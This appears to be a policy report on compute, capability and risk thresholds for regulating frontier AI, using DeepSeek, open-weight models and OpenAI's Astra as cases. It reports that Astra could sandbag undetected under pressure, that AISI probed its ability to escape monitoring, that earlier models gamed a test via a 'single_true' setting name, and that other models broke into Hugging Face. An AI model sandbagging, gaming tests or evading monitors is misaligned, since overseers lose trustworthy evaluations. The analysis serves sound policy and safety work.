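DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all four tests with less than a tenth of the training compute. It was worse than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at recalling facts, which DeepSeek attributes partly to how much of V3's training was devoted to Chinese. Before fine-tuning, V3 also scored lower than Llama on a few tests, including reading comprehension.

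DeepSeek ran most of these tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. It also concedes that paraphrased questions from older benchmarks may have leaked into the training data. Exam scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Still, the gap in compute between V3 and Llama is so large that errors of a few points wouldn't change the conclusion.

DeepSeek produced R1 mainly through reinforcement learning. To train an early version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem 16 times, checked the final answers with a program, and made the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions during this training. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The extra training for R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 chip-hours in total, about 5% of what V3 had needed, and cost roughly $294,000.

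The EU's rules on modified models could miss a case like R1. The Commission normally treats a modifier as a new provider if it uses a third of the original model's training compute, but another company turning V3 into R1 would have used only about a twentieth. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth up to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they would still leave such training out of the count.

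DeepSeek also published R1's weights under a permissive open-source licence. If the AI Act's duties had applied then, DeepSeek would have needed a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and probably nothing more unless the Commission had designated the model.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Both are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

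AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyberattacks even when it came out. So the estimate of four to seven months somewhat understates how far behind V4-Pro is.

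The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than the tests suggest. The simulated network had no defenders, and the results cover only cyber skills and don't show whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. For AI capability more broadly, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months.

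A later open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objection, but it was still far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks.

AISI doesn't report how much compute went into GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro, so we can't tell from its results which thresholds those models cross. But a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 450 trillion to reach 10^26. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore come within months of the frontier and stay well below the American threshold.

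### Better algorithms

Suppose better algorithms shrink the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of k every year. The time it takes to shrink tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, is

t = log(10) / log(k)

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP in October 2026 would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 2.1 years, in late 2028. If it falls sixfold a year, this would take about 1.3 years, until early 2028.

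Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and it falls tenfold in 1.4 to 3.9 years. Their data ended in 2023, before reasoning models, so the rate may be higher now. A three- to sixfold fall a year seems a reasonable working range, but the rate is too uncertain to use for setting a legal deadline.

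Comparing two models doesn't show how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and used about a twelfth of the compute, which as a trend would be a reduction of more than 300-fold a year. The simpler explanation is that Meta used more compute than it needed to, because it built a model that uses every parameter for every token. V3 also did much of its arithmetic at low precision, which made the operations cheaper without reducing their number.

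Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while growth in the number of models is a reason to raise it. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years to keep the number of covered models constant. To keep covering the same capability, the regulator would have to lower it about ninefold over the same two years, even if efficiency improved at the slower rate of threefold a year. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of almost a hundred. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports one proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. That would reduce the number of covered models, but the threshold would then be thirty times V3's training compute instead of three times.

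Heim and Koessler regard efficiency as natural progress rather than evasion. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that the threshold gives developers another reason to economise on compute. This is probably true for a developer whose planned training compute is just above 10^25 FLOP. For other developers, the incentive seems small compared with the millions of dollars that efficiency already saves. Chinese companies have a further reason to economise because American export controls limit their supply of chips.

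### Distillation

DeepSeek distilled R1 by training six smaller models, which other companies had released, on about 800,000 samples. Most of the samples were R1's worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. One of the six was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, whereas a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the distilled model also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding.

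The samples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model went through them two or three times. For three passes, the standard approximation gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 3 × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for that would cost less than $2,000. New York's dropped distillation clause applied only above $5 million.

One proposed remedy is to add the parent model's compute to the child's. If Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the 18 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for the Qwen2.5 series, it used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1, the parent, was also efficient and used about the same amount. The total is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distilled model would have stayed below the EU's threshold even with R1's compute counted in full.

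With a parent trained at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule has the opposite fault, because every child would cross both thresholds, even one with 1.5 billion parameters that can do little beyond school algebra. A regulator could count only a fraction of the parent's compute, but has no obvious way to choose that fraction. The rule also assumes that the developer knows the parent's compute. DeepSeek knew it because it owned the parent, but a start-up that collects answers from another company's model through a paid service would not, and it might have good reason to deny collecting them.

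Distillation has limits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at developing exploits. A distilled model presumably learns mostly what its teacher model demonstrates, and closed models tend to refuse requests for exploits.

Developers can also shrink a capable model directly. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado lists quantization (storing the parameters less precisely) and pruning (removing some of them) as well as distillation. She complains that the law can treat two models with identical capabilities differently. This matters more when someone other than the original developer compresses a frontier model, since the state laws already cover the original developer.

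### Compute spent on answering

A model can give better answers if it works on them for longer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a question many times and take the most common answer. The second method raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training.

Inference compute is the compute spent on running a model after training it. *Beyond Training* examines the EU's threshold, the 2023 American executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds nothing about inference in any of them. It suggests, as an illustration and not a measured result, that a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with inference compute.

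*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute probably couldn't use most of it. The gains level off until researchers find a better way to use the compute, as they did with reasoning models. The paper still concludes that inference is a big challenge for training-compute thresholds.

Adding inference to the training total wouldn't help much. At two operations per active parameter, a model like V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP to generate a token. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. To use them all, a model of V3's size would need about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or two millionths of its training compute, although that inference might determine whether the attack succeeded.

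A regulator could instead add up the inference of all users. The total would pass 10^25 after about 135 trillion tokens, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't calculate the total, because people run their own copies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* explains that the threshold would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself.

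That paper considers keeping 10^26 for pre-training and adding a lower threshold for some other systems, presumably those built to reason at length. This is more promising because the developer knows before release whether it has trained a model to reason. But the second threshold would have to be very low, since V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 and the extra training that produced R1 took under 2 × 10^23.

### Models trained for one field

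Biology models can be among the most advanced in their field with far less training compute than a chatbot. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released Evo 2 in 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard approximation. The company EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3, its 2024 protein-design model. Both models fall below the EU's threshold and far below the American one, though they would have exceeded the separate biological threshold in Biden's order.

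A lower compute threshold for a narrow field lets a regulator compare that field's models with each other. If Evo 2 is among the largest genome models, it is among the first models to check for new genomic capabilities.

The field is hard to define. Biden's order covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Suppose someone continues training V3 on genomes, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Biology accounts for about an eighth of the model's total compute, so the model arguably isn't primarily biological, and its total compute is also below the general threshold. A rule that counted only the compute spent on biological data would cover it. The regulator would also need to decide in advance which fields deserve their own threshold, a question that a general threshold avoids. Biology is an easy choice, and chemistry and cyber operations are plausible ones.

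A narrow model's training data may matter more than the amount of compute used to train it. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. Another developer could include them and report the same amount of compute. A lower compute threshold for biological models would therefore work better as a reason to ask about the data than as a measure of the danger.

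### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker made the general case against compute thresholds five months before V3 came out, when she ran the research lab of Cohere, a company that sells language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

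Her second claim is more damaging to a fixed threshold. Even if more compute always produced a better model, legislators would still need a reason to think that serious danger starts near 10^26 FLOP rather than at 10^24 or 10^28, and nobody has offered much of one. The evidence from DeepSeek supports her first claim, since its model outperformed one trained with twelve times as much compute.

Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, suggests supplementing or replacing compute with other tests, using thresholds that change over time, and setting clearer rules for counting operations. Hooker does not conclude that governments should leave these models unregulated.

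Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects a threshold's purpose, which they say is only to serve as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

Later evidence mostly supports Transformer's claim. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and has always found that the most capable models were closed. This support is indirect because AISI doesn't compare the models' compute. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B, but that doesn't refute the claim, because Llama wasn't the best model of its time.

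Hooker and her critics are partly answering different questions. A government that wants to know when a dangerous ability first exists should watch the largest training runs, which a compute threshold identifies. But the same threshold fails within months if the government wants safeguards on every model that has the ability. The second model that can help with a biological weapon is about as dangerous as the first, and could be more dangerous if it is free to download while a company monitors use of the first.

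### Designation by capability

The remaining remedy is to let a regulator apply the rules to a model because of what it can do, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Unlike the other remedies, this one doesn't depend on why a small model is capable. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the American law firm Fenwick, points out that distilling a large model to get below 10^25 FLOP might therefore not be enough to escape the Act.

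R1 would have been a good candidate for designation. Within a week of its release, it shared first place with o1 on one version of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers. By then anyone could download the weights. AISI stresses that releasing weights is permanent, since people can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the copies. When AISI tested V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked a few more times. A designation after release could still require the developer to assess risks and report incidents, but it would come too late to keep the weights private.

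The other problem is that the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was about as good at short cyber tasks as the best models of February, and clearly behind those of April. It would probably fail a strict comparison with the frontier, although regulators had good reason to worry about the same skills four months earlier. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That would help with small models. But she also wants the definition to keep up with "today's technological frontier", so, like Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, it would stop covering each ability once better models appeared, whereas a fixed capability threshold would continue to cover it.

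A compute threshold can at least help decide which models must be tested before release. If developers had to notify the regulator and run a short set of standard tests above 10^24 FLOP, the duty would have covered V3, R1, Evo 2 and ESM3, and the distilled Qwen model too if the count included its original training. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold that low would create a lot of unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair objection to requiring full risk assessments, but a weaker one to requiring a form and a week of testing. The threshold wouldn't keep covering models this capable for long, though. With the compute needed for a given capability falling three- to sixfold a year, a capability that took as much compute as V3 at the end of 2024 would need less than 10^24 FLOP within about thirteen months at the slower rate, and within eight at the faster one.

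## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

The leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe in a safety framework which capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but under California's SB 53 a threshold that a company set for itself can have legal force.

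### From a threat model to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of capability it tracks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model it released in September, shows how the company applies them.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and what currently stops them. The threat model for the High level is a novice trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed.

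A model has High capability if it can provide "meaningful assistance" to novices in creating known severe threats. The definition does not quantify "meaningful".

OpenAI can't ask novices to make a pathogen, so it evaluates the model with exams about laboratory work. It compares the model's scores with "indicative thresholds", which are mostly the scores of good human experts. Outside testers add their own results.

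OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, considers the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. If a model reaches the High capability threshold, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

For biology, the safeguards include training the model to refuse, running automated monitors that block dangerous answers, and banning suspicious users. OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer getting through, because it assumes that a novice would need repeated, tailored help. The threat model determines both the safeguards and the tests, so if OpenAI is wrong about what stops novices, both will address the wrong problem.

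OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three categories qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Some potentially severe risks, including nuclear and radiological ones, did not yet meet all the criteria, so OpenAI listed them separately for research.

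These criteria exclude nearly all individual misuse. A chatbot that helps someone defraud a pensioner does real harm, but not harm that OpenAI defines as severe, and fraud isn't new. OpenAI handles such cases through content policies. Astra's system card also reports tests on self-harm, sexual content and requests to commit fraud, but a bad result on those wouldn't make the model High or Critical. OpenAI therefore separates mass harm from other harm much as the state legislatures do, using capability thresholds for the first and ordinary rules of conduct for the second.

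### Three companies' levels

OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk in a similar way. Its CB-1 threshold concerns significant help with known weapons for people with only a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage, made by people with more expertise and resources. On both companies' scales, the lower level concerns how many people could carry out attacks that experts already can, and the higher level concerns how severe the worst attack could be.

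Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability level" for the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For weapons, the level depends on how much a model would help people with low to medium resources. The company also runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the critical level, which gives it time to prepare before a model reaches that level. OpenAI can achieve something similar by acting when it only suspects that a model has crossed a threshold.

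The companies disagree about whether to treat large-scale manipulation as a catastrophic danger or as a breach of the terms of service. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and handles it through rules on model behaviour and limits on political campaigning. Google DeepMind later added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess.

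The levels have no common unit, so nobody can calculate whether "meaningful" help at one company is the same amount as "significant" help at another. If two companies put their models at the lower level, a regulator couldn't conclude that the models were equally dangerous.

### How Astra became Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened (strongly protected against attack) real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

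OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra met this test, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It tightened security around the model, began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard.

So the threshold had practical effects before anyone established that Astra had crossed it. This seems sensible, because a developer that waited for proof would be working without safeguards on a model that might need them. The exact wording of the threshold also matters less, since "cannot rule out" includes models well below it.

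OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited early evidence about Astra and the July breach, in which other OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as reasons for further precautions. The company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. These measures can't all be credited to the capability threshold, because the breach alone might have prompted them.

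OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later.

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Astra scored 100%. But OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it had memorized. So OpenAI built a second set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

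OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

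Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Irregular may define "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI does. But the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and the two detailed examples from OpenAI's expert-led tests are one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited Irregular's results and rated Astra as High. The threshold's wording left room for either reading, and OpenAI chose the more cautious one, at some commercial cost.

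### One model, different users

OpenAI released Astra but restricted access to its strongest cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the restriction on the day of the designation. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first. Organisations and individuals approved for Daybreak Blue, a form of access for people who defend computer systems, were next.

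OpenAI tested Astra with requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them on standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For requests to test a system's defences by attacking it, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a third set of advanced requests, many of which presumably go beyond defensive work.

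A security engineer at a hospital can ask Astra to prove that a flaw in the hospital's software is exploitable, if OpenAI has approved her. Someone with an ordinary account will usually get a refusal. A member of an approved organisation who hasn't turned on extra account security gets only standard access. OpenAI also has a stricter setting for accounts it considers risky, which makes the model refuse many requests it would accept from an ordinary user.

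After classifying the model, OpenAI sorted its users, whereas the legal thresholds in the earlier sections sort models or developers. Sorting users can preserve much of the model's benefit, because the people who repair software often need the same skills as those who attack it. It also gives a developer an alternative to withholding the whole model.

OpenAI lists stolen accounts and users who split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces as threats to this arrangement. While testing the safeguards, it found other ways around them that it had to fix. The monitors also flag harmless activity, and Axios reports that they could stop long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The approach depends on OpenAI running the model on its own computers, so it wouldn't work for an open-weight model.

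A legal capability threshold should apply to the model with its safeguards off. Astra is a poor tool for making exploits with standard access, but its safeguards exist only because of what it can do without them. The European Commission takes the same view when a provider asks to leave the Act's stricter class.

### Exam scores and the High level

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry. The table gives Astra's results on the four tests for that level. The last column counts every refusal as a correct answer, because the model may have been able to answer some of the questions it refused.

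| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds the threshold on three of four tests, so OpenAI classes it as High as a precaution. The fourth test covers tacit knowledge, which people normally learn only by doing. Astra's real ability on this test is between 63% and 90%, and the threshold is 80%, so whether it passes the threshold depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused. Better safety training has made this problem worse, because more refusals leave less evidence of a model's ability. For the Critical level, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version that has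 not been trained to refuse.

The thresholds are also rough. For the last test, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which depends on two or three people. OpenAI thinks this test and the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated, meaning models now score too well for the results to distinguish between them, and it may retire both tests.

The Critical level in biology is harder still to measure. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model makes predictions about proteins and viruses, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It says three of them are difficult to set, and it consulted 14 outside experts on those three.

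Tests can overstate a model's ability. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that only one did, because the name of a setting in the test environment contained "single_true".

For safety, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound, since better instructions, more time, extra training or new tools could bring out abilities that its testers missed. An attacker has months after release to find these improvements, while the company's testers may have had weeks.

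A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model that can't hide what it is doing. The finding doesn't show that Astra hid anything in its real evaluations, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with Astra, the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 8.8% of them, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done.

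### A laboratory trial with novices

The direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to observe them working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

Half the participants could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Everyone worked alone, without a protocol, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main test was whether they could complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus widely used in gene therapy.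 The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). This one-person difference is well within what chance would produce.

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With a true rate of 6.6% in the internet group, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

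Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and those with language models succeeded about six days sooner. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimate that language models multiply the chance of completing the three main tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. If seven novices in a hundred would succeed with the internet alone, about nine would with a language model, but anything from five to sixteen is plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

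The logs show why the models' high exam scores didn't lead to finished experiments. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

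For a threshold such as OpenAI's High level, the trial shows that expert-level exam scores are a poor measure of what novices can do with a model. OpenAI says that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion that Astra is High. But the trial can't show that the mid-2025 models were below the threshold, partly because it was too small and partly because nobody has specified how large an improvement counts as "meaningful". If a company set the threshold at a tenfold improvement, the results could probably rule out that the models reached it, but they couldn't if the threshold were a doubling.

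The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Participants had only a short course in using language models, which a determined attacker could easily improve on. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models tested are more than a year old, and Astra has never been through a comparable public trial. Repeating the experiment for each new model would take two months of laboratory work, plus time to recruit participants and analyse the results, and the developer would probably have released another model by then.

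The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, helped pay for the study. It had one seat on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial. The researchers registered their main test in advance, which makes it hard to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Companies judging their own models

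The company that profits from a model also makes the decision at each step, from the threat model to the safeguards. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose the tests and thresholds, interpreted the scores, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. It seems to have been strict with itself over Astra, but nothing guarantees that it will be strict next time or that another company would be.

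Companies can also change their frameworks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework update allowed it to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above "medium risk". The argument for such a clause is that holding back a model does little good if the public can get an equivalent elsewhere. But if every company adopts the clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined in 2023. A company that rewrites its thresholds just as its models reach them may be learning from experience or making its requirements easier to meet. Outsiders can tell which only by comparing the versions.

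OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal use and one before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI had by then held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Holding back a model is costly, so this decision is better evidence of good faith than a description of committees.

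Outside testers also help, but the company sets the terms. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could escape monitoring and found that it had some of the necessary abilities. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would actually evade monitors. An evaluator with a legal right of access could insist on completing such tests.

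### Risk thresholds

A capability threshold does not account for how likely the harm is. If a model can help a novice make a weapon, the danger still depends on how many novices try to make one.

A risk threshold directly sets a limit on acceptable risk. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use rules like this. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic failure in an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

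Here is how one might work for biology. Let A be the expected number of serious attempts a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and q the chance with it. If attempts are rare, the extra probability of a successful attack in a given year is roughly

A × (q − p)

The laboratory trial's central estimate is about 7% without a language model and 9% with one. If the three laboratory tasks were the only obstacle and one novice made a serious attempt every ten years, A would be 0.1 and the extra risk would be 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500. With one attempt a century, the extra risk would be one in 5,000. A threshold of one in 1,000 would rule out releasing the model without safeguards in the first case but allow it in the second.

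The model is equally capable in both cases, but the answer changes with the number of attempts. No test of a model can measure that number, and I made up the values used here. Aviation engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on novices who use AI to make biological weapons.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable (a risk threshold), use that figure to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. The risk threshold gives a reason for setting a capability threshold at one level rather than another, which a criterion such as "meaningful assistance" doesn't. They also think that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk threshold, since the public bears the risk. If risk estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part in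 decisions.

Even a bad estimate has some use, because a company has to write down its assumptions to make it. An outsider could then object that one attempt a century is too optimistic. A company's judgment that a model's help isn't "meaningful" is much harder to dispute. The danger is false precision, since a company under pressure to release a model could adjust A until it got the answer it wanted.

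### Why legislators use proxies

Most statutes use compute and revenue, although capability may be more closely tied to the danger than compute is. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers a possible alternative, a definition based on how far a system trails the best in the world on benchmarks. That works in a proposal about auditing, where readers mostly know which companies it means. Under a statute, a developer facing a fine would want to know which benchmarks count, who runs them, with what tools and how many attempts, and what happens if the results conflict.

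A law that named the tests for a capability threshold would have needed amending within a couple of years. OpenAI has already dropped both of the tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because models had saturated them, and it may soon drop two of its four for biology.

It could instead describe the capability in words, as OpenAI does. The wording would last longer, but the outcome of each case would depend on a dispute between experts. To prove that a model gives novices meaningful help, a prosecutor might need something like the laboratory trial, and a trial with 153 people was inconclusive. Courts would also have to decide whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

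These disputes mostly don't arise over compute and revenue, because both sides in a lawsuit could probably agree on rough figures, even if neither thinks those figures measure danger very well.

Statutes usually compromise by using a proxy to choose which developers they cover and leaving the capability test to someone else. SB 53 leaves the test to the companies. President Trump's 2026 order goes further and has an agency, the NSA, also decide what is covered. An agency can replace a saturated test without waiting for a new law, and it doesn't profit from the result. But it needs qualified staff. OpenAI's browser test took 41 hours of computer time and required experts to check Astra's findings, and a civilian regulator would have to compete with OpenAI to hire those experts.

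## Tiered federal bills in the United States

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give part of this work to private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and only the largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor. It would also bar states from making certain rules of their own on the same subjects.

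### Three tiers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the familiar compute threshold. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The copy on Trahan's website prints the number as "10✖26", which would cover any model trained with more than 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* has 10^26.)

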